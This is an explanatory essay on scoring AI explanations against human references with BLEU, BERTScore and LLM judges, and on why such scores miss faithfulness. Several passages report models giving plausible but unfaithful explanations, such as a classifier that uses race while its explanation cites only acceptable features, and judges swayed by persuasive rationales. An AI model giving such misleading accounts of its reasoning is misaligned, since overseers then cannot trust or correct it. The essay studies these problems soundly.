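# Scoring AI explanations against reference explanations, and what the scores miss

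## What an explanation score can measure

Many AI systems now give a reason along with an answer. A language model that judges how two sentences relate can also say why its judgement is right, and a system that plans a car's path can name the pedestrian it is slowing down for. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people, often grade these reasons the same way they grade answers. A benchmark includes a reference explanation, which counts as the right one, and the system's explanation earns more points the closer it is to the reference. Any score that rises with closeness is a reference-matching score, whether a program counts shared words or another language model does the grading.

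Most reference explanations come from people. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that more than 90% of them used human annotators. These annotators justify the true label, which is different from explaining why a model gave that answer.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the correct label is contradiction. An annotator who could see the correct label wrote the reference explanation: "Holds a stick implies using hands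 so it is not empty-handed."

Suppose a model also answers "contradiction" and explains that the adult has a stick in hand, so the adult's hands are not empty. This explanation is close to the reference in wording and even closer in meaning, so almost any reference-matching score will rate it well. But the model might have reached "contradiction" another way. In this collection, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradicting hypotheses, and a classifier that reads only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time, as Camburu and colleagues note. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the data without being a good reason for it. If the model has learnt to treat "empty-handed" as a sign of contradiction, it could have chosen the label without using the fact that the adult has a stick.

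### Four properties of an explanation

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to people. Suppose the model labels the stick pair "neutral" and explains that the adult may have put the stick down before walking away. A quick reader could well accept this. But suppose the word "walking" actually triggered the label, because the training data often paired it with "neutral". The explanation is then plausible, but it supports the wrong answer and leaves out what drove the model. A reader who believed it would wrongly expect the model to answer "neutral" wherever time might pass between two sentences.

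Explanations like this sway those who read them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of other models' answers. When a wrong answer came with a plain, plausible explanation, the judges' rejection rate fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Deliberately persuasive explanations were no more effective, lowering it by 12.5 points. Judges passed 36–39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was added, against 10% when the added text offered no support. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings on commonsense questions and found that model-written rationales also shifted people's ratings, sometimes towards implausible answers.

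Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader but not a doctor, who sees that the reasoning is flawed.

Correctness of content means that the explanation's claims about the case are true and support the right answer, regardless of what drove the model. For the stick pair, a proof in formal logic that nobody can both hold a stick and hold nothing would be correct. Most readers could not follow the proof, so they would not find it plausible. If the model had relied on the word "empty-handed", a logician could not learn from the proof how the model works. Some papers use another name for this property. *Remedy-R* (2025), a paper on grading translations, calls an explanation "faithful" when the source sentence and the translation support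 its claims. That is close to correctness of content, and it does not address where the model's grade came from.

Faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation reports what drove the model's own answer. An explanation can be faithful without having any of the other properties. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out that a printout of a model's raw weights is perfectly faithful by definition, but no one could use it to predict what the model will do. No one would find it a convincing reason either, and it contains no claim about sticks or hands.

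Nobody can judge faithfulness from an explanation's text alone, so researchers use intervention tests. They change one thing (the input, the stated reasoning or an internal state of the model) and measure how the output changes. For the stick pair, a tester could rewrite the premise so that the adult holds nothing. The right label would then be "neutral", because the premise leaves open whether the adult is walking. A model that had used the stick should drop "contradiction". A model that had relied on the word "empty-handed" will probably keep it, which would cast doubt on its explanation about the stick.

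The last property is simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how an explanation can have this property and few other merits. The example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a rule that attributes the predictions to race could reproduce most of the model's outputs. The rule would be a false account of the model and a bad reason to expect an arrest, and Rudin expects it would confuse a judge. Conversely, *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a classifier that does use race and gender, and an explanation that mimics its outputs while citing only acceptable features such as earlier jail terms.

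A true and sensible explanation can also fail to predict the model's other answers. GPT-4 told Chen and colleagues that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, is hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said that it isn't. Across many explanations, plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (0.012). By comparison, the raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.388.

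Researchers disagree on whether simulatability is a separate property from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues class it as a special case of faithfulness in which a human does the predicting, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a test of faithfulness. In one case from that paper, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma about a car and chose to let the car drive straight on into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle predicts no swerve in either version, so the failed prediction exposes a bad explanation. A successful prediction is weaker evidence, as Rudin's example shows. The rule about race predicts well as long as race correlates with age and criminal record, but it fails on two people who differ only in race. Good prediction therefore supports faithfulness only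 if the test inputs include cases where the stated reason and its rivals lead to different predictions.

### Highlights, free text and chains of thought

Explanations of text models come in three main forms. Highlights mark the input words that matter to the answer, which for the stick pair might be "stick" and "empty-handed". Free-text explanations are sentences that may bring in outside knowledge, such as the fact that holding something takes a hand, and the model usually writes them after its answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

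The order matters because it limits what can have caused what. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes it out in terms of an input x, an answer ŷ, an explanation z and reasoning text r:

- Explanation after the answer: ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)
- Chain of thought before the answer: r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)

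In the first line, the model draws ŷ without access to z, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer, though it might still describe the cause accurately. In the second line, r can affect the answer, but the model also has x and may base the answer on that alone. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two orders in how well explanations predicted the model's behavior.

A stricter design hides the input from the last step. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation and another to choose the label from that explanation alone, and argued that this gives more reason to trust that correct labels rest on the right reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show the gap in that argument with a thought experiment about highlights. In their model, a selector picks out words and a predictor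 sees only those words. The input is a film review that calls a history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that the film is so short. In the training data, "Iran" signals a negative review more strongly than "disappointed" does, but people would avoid citing it, and the selector has learnt to imitate human highlights. The selector therefore chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor uses only the highlighted word, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the answer. An explanation-writing network could do the same with "empty-handed", choosing the label by a shortcut and then writing a plausible explanation from which the second network recovers it.

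### Why people cannot grade faithfulness by reading

Most later work cites the rules in an opinion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The first is that researchers should say which property they are evaluating. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. A judge who reads a risk model's prediction beside its explanation will take the explanation for the model's reasoning, and an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

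They then rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality as a measure of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They also rule out gold labels, the answers that annotators have marked as right. A test of faithfulness has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels reflect what people think the model should do rather than what it did. Reference explanations have the same problem. If the model calls the stick pair "neutral", the reference still explains why the label should be "contradiction", so an accurate account of the model's error would score badly against it.

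An explanation that helps users does not necessarily reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted content words more and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights are related to the model's reasoning.

This division is now standard. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists overlap with human highlights under plausibility, and tests that remove or replace words and watch the model under faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) departs from it by having two experts read over 1,000 chains of thought and label each one faithful or unfaithful from visible signs such as skipped steps. Shen and colleagues accept that the internal reasoning is unobservable and use the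 signs as a substitute. The experts' final labels agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.81 and 0.97. This shows that they applied the same criteria, but not that their labels were correct, because a model can take a shortcut to its answer and still write a chain with no visible flaws.

Still, the ban is probably a little too strict. If a chain supports one answer and the model then gives another, a reader can see that the chain does not account for the answer. Readers can therefore sometimes catch an unfaithful explanation, but they cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

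Testing the model instead of asking people has its own difficulties, because every such test assumes something about how reasoning shows up in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions in the literature, which they did not necessarily endorse:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
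- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that large language models fit all three badly. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, removing a comma can change a prediction, and a model may keep predicting a sentiment after a tester deletes every word that expresses one. They acknowledge that the last observation can also count against an explanation, if the explanation credits words whose removal changes nothing.

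Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, but they don't formally define this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts a formal definition for explanations that score parts of the input for relevance. It defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict how those interventions change the output, to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way.

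Scoring explanations by degree also allows for explanations that are true but incomplete. A model might use both the stick and the word "empty-handed" and mention only the stick. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) would call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. But for someone checking whether a model relies on a shortcut, the omitted part may be what they need to know.

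A reference-matching score appears to reward plausibility and, if the reference is sound, correctness of content. Someone overseeing a model has to decide whether to accept its answers, find the causes of faults, and predict what it will do next. These tasks may require explanations with different properties, so we need to know which property the score rewards in practice and which an overseer needs.

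## How reference-matching scores work, and what e-SNLI showed

A reference-matching score starts with reference explanations, which someone writes or extracts, usually under instructions about what a good one contains. Researchers then choose a function that measures how similar two texts are and a way to combine the results for thousands of items into one number. Benchmarks in driving and medicine follow the same steps with other kinds of references. e-SNLI is a good example to study because Camburu and colleagues documented each step and then compared the scores with their own grading of the explanations.

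### Writing the references

The e-SNLI references come from 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a sentence pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation. The explanation had to include at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way, and some other words to connect them.

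The rules varied with the label. For an entailment, workers had to highlight something in the premise, and for a contradiction, something in both sentences. For a neutral pair, they could highlight only the hypothesis. An entailment explanation also had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain, but a single reason was enough for a neutral or contradictory pair. Because one reason was enough for those pairs, the reference can leave out others that are just as good, and a model that gives one of those will match it poorly.

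Software in the browser blocked explanations of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. Some workers saved effort by filling in a template instead, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair without explaining why it is neutral. Camburu and colleagues compiled a list of such templates and flagged every explanation with an edit distance below 10 from one of them, meaning that fewer than ten small changes would turn it into the filled-in template. They had workers write new explanations to replace the flagged ones, which made up 11% of the total. One of the models they later trained on the data still explained a neutral answer with "Just because", nearly the whole premise, and "does not mean they pose for a picture".

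They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit when a worker stated only some of the required reasons. The final error rate was 9.62%. Entailment explanations were the worst, at 19.55%, compared with 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. Workers often gave one reason where an entailment needed several. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain, so workers just restated it.

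Each training pair has one reference explanation, and each validation or test pair has three. The extra references give a model more ways to match, but they also show how much annotators differed, even in how much they wrote about the same pair and label. In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) found that the longest explanation of each validation pair averaged about 18.3 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the shortest about 9.1.

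### Counting shared words

To compare a model's explanation with these references, Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a text shares with a reference, for n from 1 to 4. For each n it computes a precision:

- pₙ = Σ min(C(g), R(g)) / Σ C(g)

The sums run over the distinct n-grams g in the model's explanation. C(g) is the number of times g occurs there, and R(g) is the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. The minimum "clips" the count, so a model gets no extra credit for repeating a word more often than the reference does.

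Precision alone would favour very short texts, which contain few words that could be wrong. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty B, where c is the length of the explanation and r the length of the reference:

- B = 1 if c > r, and B = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise
- BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The reference for the stick pair is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", which has 11 words if "empty-handed" counts as one. Suppose a model writes the same sentence without "not". It now claims that a person holding a stick is empty-handed, which is false and no longer supports "contradiction". The overlap is as follows:

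| n | N-grams in the model's sentence | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10/10 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 6/7 |

Only the n-grams that contain "is empty-handed" lack a match. The four precisions multiply to 2/3, and the fourth root of that is 0.904. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 11/10), or 0.905. The explanation therefore gets a BLEU score of 81.8 out of 100, even though it means the opposite of the reference.

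One of the e-SNLI models made this kind of mistake on a pair about firefighters coming out of a subway station. It wrote that they "are putting out of a subway station", and that this doesn't imply they are putting out a fire. The explanation would have been correct with "coming" in place of the first "putting", but the graders gave it zero.

BLEU can also give a low score to an explanation that people prefer. In another e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a man with an oven mitt is about to cook some meat, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking something to eat. The reference explains in 25 words that meat is a food and that an oven mitt implies cooking. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote: "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of three annotators preferred GPT-3's version. But it shares four of its nine words with the reference ("is", "food", "eat" and one "to", since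 clipping removes the other) and no sequence of two or more words. Its BLEU score is zero, or about 1.1 with a common smoothing rule that replaces the zero counts with small fractions.

Length alone can also lower a score substantially. If the only reference were as long as e-SNLI's longest explanations and the model's explanation were as short as the dataset's shortest, the brevity penalty would cut the score to 36% of its original value, even if every n-gram matched.

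To score a whole test set, researchers add up the matches and the totals over all items, then divide. A missing "not" removes only a few matching n-grams out of many thousands, so the final score hardly changes.

### BLEU and human grades on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues trained three small neural networks on the data. One chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. The other two wrote the explanation first and based the label on it alone. One of these had an attention mechanism, which let it draw on individual words of both sentences as it wrote.

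To find out what a good BLEU score would be, e-SNLI scored one human explanation for each test pair against the other two, and scored the models' explanations against the same two. It then graded each model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs where the model had chosen the right label. The human figure in the last column below comes from the earlier check of 1,000 references.

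| Who wrote the explanation | BLEU | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 22.51 | about 90% |
| Network that chose the label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Network that explained first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Network that explained first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The weakest network scored as well as a person on BLEU, and the other two scored higher. But about two-thirds of the weakest network's explanations and more than a third of the best network's were wrong. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and used human grading instead.

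BLEU scores put the three networks in the same order as the graders did, which is limited evidence in BLEU's favour. A random ordering of three models would be right one time in six, and with about 80 graded explanations per model, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Still, a score that works poorly on single explanations can be useful for comparing systems, because random errors partly cancel out over a large test set. The comparison is also fairest when, as here, all the models learned from the same references and so picked up the same style.

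BLEU depends much more on style when the models being compared were trained differently. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on e-SNLI and reached a BLEU of 33.7. Training on only 100 explanations was enough to beat the previous record of about 27.6. More recent models that were not trained on e-SNLI score far lower. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) had four language models explain 840 e-SNLI pairs. The best, GPT-4o mini, scored 3.9 on the same 100-point scale, and 5.1 after seeing four examples from the dataset. The set-ups differ, since Dhaini and colleagues told their models not to reveal the label. Still, GPT-4o mini's explanations are unlikely to be several times worse than those of a small network from 2018, which were wrong two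 times out of three.

Abzianidze suggests that a score that works for translation fails for explanations because a pair of sentences and a label constrain an explanation much less than a source sentence constrains its translation. He notes that researchers have therefore resorted to grading samples of 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow, hard to replicate and not representative. He proposes replacing free text with structured explanations derived from formal proofs, so that a program can check them part by part.

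### Comparing meanings instead of words

A different response to BLEU's failures is to measure similarity of meaning. BERTScore uses BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. Words with similar meanings in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are. With reference words x₁ to xₖ and explanation words y₁ to yₘ, BERTScore pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text:

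- Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- Recall: R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-3's sentence about cooking now gets credit, because "cooking" can match "cook". The stick sentence without "not" is still a problem. Suppose its ten words match their counterparts perfectly and the best match for the reference's "not" has a cosine of 0.5. Precision is then 1, recall is 10.5/11, and the F1 score is 0.98. In practice, leaving out "not" would also change the other words' vectors slightly, but ten of the eleven reference words still appear in the sentence.

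BERTScore is also hard to interpret because its values bunch together. Across all the models and prompts that Dhaini and colleagues tried on e-SNLI, it ranged only from 0.872 to 0.885. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a story-generation benchmark, compared it with language-model judges over 32 system configurations. On a ten-point scale, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 and the judges' grades from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.704, so the small differences in BERTScore carried some information.

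Two studies from 2021 tested how well such scores track human ratings of individual explanations. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked people to explain three small cause-and-effect diagrams, such as one where a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations for informativeness and clarity, and the researchers used the top-rated ones as references. The rank correlation with informativeness was 0.13 for BLEU, 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEURT, which is also built on BERT but has extra training in comparing sentences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric ranked the explanations exactly as the raters did, and 0 would mean no relation. These figures may overstate the agreement, since the researchers had removed explanations on which raters disagreed.

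The scores sometimes failed to match the ratings of individual explanations. "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" got the top rating of 7 for both qualities but a BLEU score of zero. A top-rated explanation of another diagram had a BERTScore of 0.20, and so did a garbled one that ended "cost then buys??" and was rated 2 for informativeness.

Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, ran a larger study with 3,566 model-written explanations of answers about images. Human raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer. BERTScore correlated best with their ratings overall, at 0.293, compared with 0.216 for BLEU. BERTScore's correlation was 0.431 on simple questions about pictures, 0.189 on a version of e-SNLI with images as premises, and 0.138 on film scenes that called for guesses about people's motives. On the film scenes, BLEU had no significant correlation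 with the ratings. Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations of these scenes are more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. If so, reference matching works best when an answer has only one obvious explanation.

Despite these results, researchers still use the scores because they are cheap. Kayser and colleagues used a mix of BERTScore and word-overlap scores to choose their models' settings, since human ratings would have cost too much. In 2026, Sun reported BLEU and BERTScore against e-SNLI references as a sign of how plausible the explanations would seem to users. This is a more modest claim than saying the scores measure correctness, but the correlations above support it only weakly.

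Dhaini and colleagues make a different case for these scores. They gave the explanations to classifiers as extra input and report that explanations with higher BLEU and BERTScore improved accuracy more. The evidence is mixed, however. GPT-4o mini's explanations matched the references better after it had seen examples, but they raised accuracy by 17.1 points, compared with 19.4 without examples. Human explanations helped most on e-SNLI, but Camburu and colleagues had found that a network could recover the correct label from the human explanation alone 96.83% of the time. Much of the benefit could therefore come from giving away the answer, which the language models were instructed not to do.

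### Faults in the references

Even a perfect measure of similarity would reward a model for copying a bad reference. The clearest examples come from CoS-E, a dataset of crowdworkers' explanations for commonsense questions. Narang and colleagues found that many of these explanations made no sense. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the reference explanation is "health complications". For another, about a girl who thinks boys have cooties, the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed".

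Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for CoS-E, which scored a BLEU of 0.51, while their model, which had trained on the dataset, scored 5.17. They thought the model had probably learned quirks of the references, and did not take its higher score as proof that it explained better than they did. When crowdworkers judged whether explanations supported the answers, they accepted 16% of the CoS-E references and 30% of the model's explanations.

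e-SNLI's references are much better, but how much better depends on who checks them. By Camburu and colleagues' own grading, about 90% were correct. The crowdworkers in Narang and colleagues' study accepted 78% of them, and 90% of the model's explanations. A model can therefore match the references less closely because it has improved on them.

A reference can also be right for one input and wrong for a slightly different one. To build their image version of e-SNLI, Kayser and colleagues replaced each premise with the photograph it described and kept the explanation. In a sample, 36% of the explanations were incorrect after the swap, because they depended on the wording of the text or because the photograph showed more than the text had said. After filtering and some rewriting, raters judged that 82.8% of the references justified the answer at least weakly, but gave only 55.1% a clear "yes".

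Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, asked directly whether readers prefer the references. Annotators saw a question, its correct answer and two explanations, one by a crowdworker and one by GPT-3, and chose between them. GPT-3 had seen some examples first. When these came from the datasets, annotators chose the e-SNLI reference 63.6% of the time and GPT-3's explanation 24.8% of the time, with the rest ties. When the researchers wrote better examples themselves, the results were:

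| Dataset | Preferred the reference | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA, a more careful set for the same task | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

Readers in 2021 still slightly preferred the e-SNLI references to explanations from a model that is now very old. But in about half of the comparisons, they liked the model's explanation at least as much, and a reference-matching score would have penalised it for every departure from the reference.

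Reader preference is also an imperfect standard. Wiegreffe and colleagues had annotators rate several properties of each explanation and say whether it was acceptable overall. Acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31), less with whether the explanation supported the label (0.22) or was factual (0.17), and almost not at all with whether it added new information (0.05). So the human ratings that researchers use to validate automatic scores partly measure how well a text reads.

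### Language models as judges

Many recent evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), which tests answers to questions about company reports, is typical. Its judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and returns only a number for "correct", "incomplete" or "incorrect", which researchers can average over the test set. On 330 answers, the best of three judge set-ups agreed with the human grader 68.7% of the time under a strict count. Under a lenient count that merged "correct" with "incomplete", each of the three agreed with the human 82–84% of the time. The judges had more trouble telling correct answers from incomplete ones than identifying incorrect ones.

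A judge that understands both texts should notice a missing "not" and recognise a paraphrase. This removes the faults in the worked example, and on many tasks judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found 36 models whose grades correlated with human grades at 0.80 or higher. A judge can correlate well with people and still be consistently harsher than they are, so the paper then applied a stricter test. Of the 36 models, 23 agreed with the annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another, and 4 agreed more closely.

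Explanations have received less study. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reports moderate to strong correlations between LLM judges and people on tasks such as summarization, with results that depend on the judge model and the wording of the prompt. It also notes that this research had not focused on the quality of explanations of AI systems. The studies that do cover explanations give mixed results, and all of them are small:

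- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had judges and 12 people rate 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, but less on whether it was brief enough, a point on which the people also disagreed with one another.
- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared judges with a legal expert on passages that were supposed to explain how a model classified human rights cases. Agreement was fair at best, and with only 30 documents even that figure was unreliable. The expert's judgements were stable, while the models often disagreed about the same document.
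- *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three judges and a user study of models' explanations of their own answers. The highest was 0.498, for coherence, which a larger sample might have confirmed. On trustworthiness, two judges agreed closely with each other (0.862), but neither agreed with the third at all.

Judges do well when the criterion is specific and the facts are available, as with the cause of a software bug. They do worse on broad qualities such as trustworthiness, where it isn't clear what a correct grade would be. The judges in the last study were open models from 2025, so stronger models may do better on specific criteria, but it is less obvious that they would do better on broad ones.

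A reference makes the judge's task more specific, but the judge then depends on what the reference contains. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers 0.291 to 0.339 out of 1 on average, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. In a set of 624 answers, reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete.

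These were short factual answers, but the imbalance is probably at least as great for explanations, which can differ from a reference in more ways. Reference scoring is therefore useful mainly for confirming that an explanation is correct. If a careful judge finds that an explanation matches a good reference, its content is very likely correct, but an explanation that doesn't match could be either wrong or correct in a different way.

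A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told a range of models to grade against them. Grading became much less reliable because the judges relied on their prior knowledge instead, and common changes to the prompt did not fix this. Disregarding a reference like "health complications" for the printer question might even make the grades fairer. But the score would then reflect the judge's own assessment of the explanation, and a reader of the benchmark could not tell which items were graded against the reference and which were not.

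Some researchers score explanations without a reference. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people would accept an explanation, using annotators' yes-or-no judgements. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, compared a model of this kind with three LLM-based scorers that also work without references, on inference, fact-checking and the detection of false claims in summaries. The acceptability model's scores correlated best with human ratings on all three tasks. Such a model doesn't penalise a good explanation for differing from a reference, but it is explicitly trained to predict plausibility, meaning whether people find the explanation acceptable.

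### What better similarity leaves unchanged

BERTScore and LLM judges have mostly solved BLEU's problem of penalizing explanations that use different words for the same meaning, but they still compare each explanation with a reference. Kayser and colleagues give the example of a picture of a happy girl. One explanation of the answer that she is happy could point to her smile, and another to the goal her team has just scored. Both can be correct, but they are not paraphrases, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would rate them as different. More references would help, but no one can list every good reason in advance.

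When the model's answer is wrong, the reference explains a different answer from the one the model gave, so benchmarks usually leave these cases out or give them no points. Camburu and colleagues graded only the explanations of correct labels, and Kayser and colleagues' overall score sets an explanation to zero whenever the answer is wrong. This makes sense for a leaderboard, but it discards the cases that someone looking for faults most needs to understand.

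In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes three young men in hoods who stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but one of the networks predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. The explanation scored zero, but Camburu and colleagues thought it was reasonable and took it as a sign that the network had missed the words "facing the camera". If they were right, an explanation with a score of zero helped identify the cause of the error.

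## Why a match does not show the model's reasons

Camburu and colleagues could learn something from the explanation about the three men in hoods only because they assumed it reflected how the network had chosen "neutral". A reference-matching score does not test that assumption. For a test set of N items, the score is an average:

- Score = (1/N) Σᵢ s(eᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the model's explanation of item i, Rᵢ is the reference, and s is a measure of closeness, such as BLEU or the grade from an LLM judge. Some benchmarks also give s the input and the model's answer. The formula does not depend on how the model reached that answer. Two models that give the same answers and explanations get the same score, even if one of them ignored half of the input. A better s would still score them equally, because it would still receive only the text.

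Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) make the same point with a causal diagram in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI). In the diagram, plausibility depends on the explanation and the human reference, while "truthfulness", their word for faithfulness, depends on the explanation and the model. Once the explanation is fixed, the two are independent, so a high plausibility score adds no information about the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces the problem to comparing explanations with prior human knowledge, which does not depend on the model. The case is different if the reference comes from a known mechanism, and a catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists such comparisons separately.

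### Two classifiers with the same score

Two invented systems, A and B, show what the score misses. Each has a classifier, which chooses a label for a pair of sentences (a premise and a hypothesis), and a writer, which explains the label. A's classifier reads both sentences, while B's reads only the hypothesis. Both use the same writer, which receives both sentences and the chosen label.

A tester picks 100 e-SNLI pairs for which both classifiers choose the correct label. Such pairs are easy to find. In 2018, a network that read both sentences labeled about 84% of the test pairs correctly, and one that read only the hypothesis labeled 67% correctly, so both must have been right on at least 51%. The writer gets the same input in A and B, so it produces the same 100 explanations in both. An LLM judge accepts 90 of them as matching the references.

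The tester then rewrites each premise, but not the hypothesis, so that a different label becomes correct. In the stick pair, for example, the adult now holds nothing.

| Invented results on 100 pairs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the original pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Explanations that match the reference | 90 | 90 |
| Labels that change when the premise changes | 88 | 0 |

B's result is zero because its classifier never receives the premise. Adding the edited pairs to the benchmark would make the labels alone enough to tell the two systems apart.

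For the stick pair, both systems explain that holding a stick takes a hand. This may be a fair account of A. It is a false account of B, whose classifier had no access to the word "stick", but B's explanation still passes.

Suppose B gets a new writer that accurately describes how the classifier works: "The word 'empty-handed' usually signals a contradiction." B would then lose nearly all its points. This explanation shares the words "a" and "empty-handed" with the reference but no sequence of two or more words, so its BLEU score is zero. An LLM judge would reject it too, correctly given its task, because it doesn't explain why the premise and hypothesis conflict. The e-SNLI rules also made a reference like this very unlikely, since workers had to highlight words in both sentences of a contradictory pair.

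Jin and colleagues give a similar case with images. A classifier labels a picture "bee", and its explanation highlights the flower and names it in the text. People recognise a bee by the insect, so the explanation has low plausibility. But it shows the user that the classifier relies on the background, which a developer would want to know because the classifier might also label a fly on a flower "bee".

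### Are correct explanations hard to fake?

The best defence of reference scoring comes from an experiment in the e-SNLI paper. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. On the first 100 test pairs, they counted 6.83 correct explanations, allowing partial credit. The same kind of network, trained to choose labels from the hypothesis alone, got 66 of the same 100 right. By this measure, shortcuts produced correct labels about ten times as often as correct explanations.

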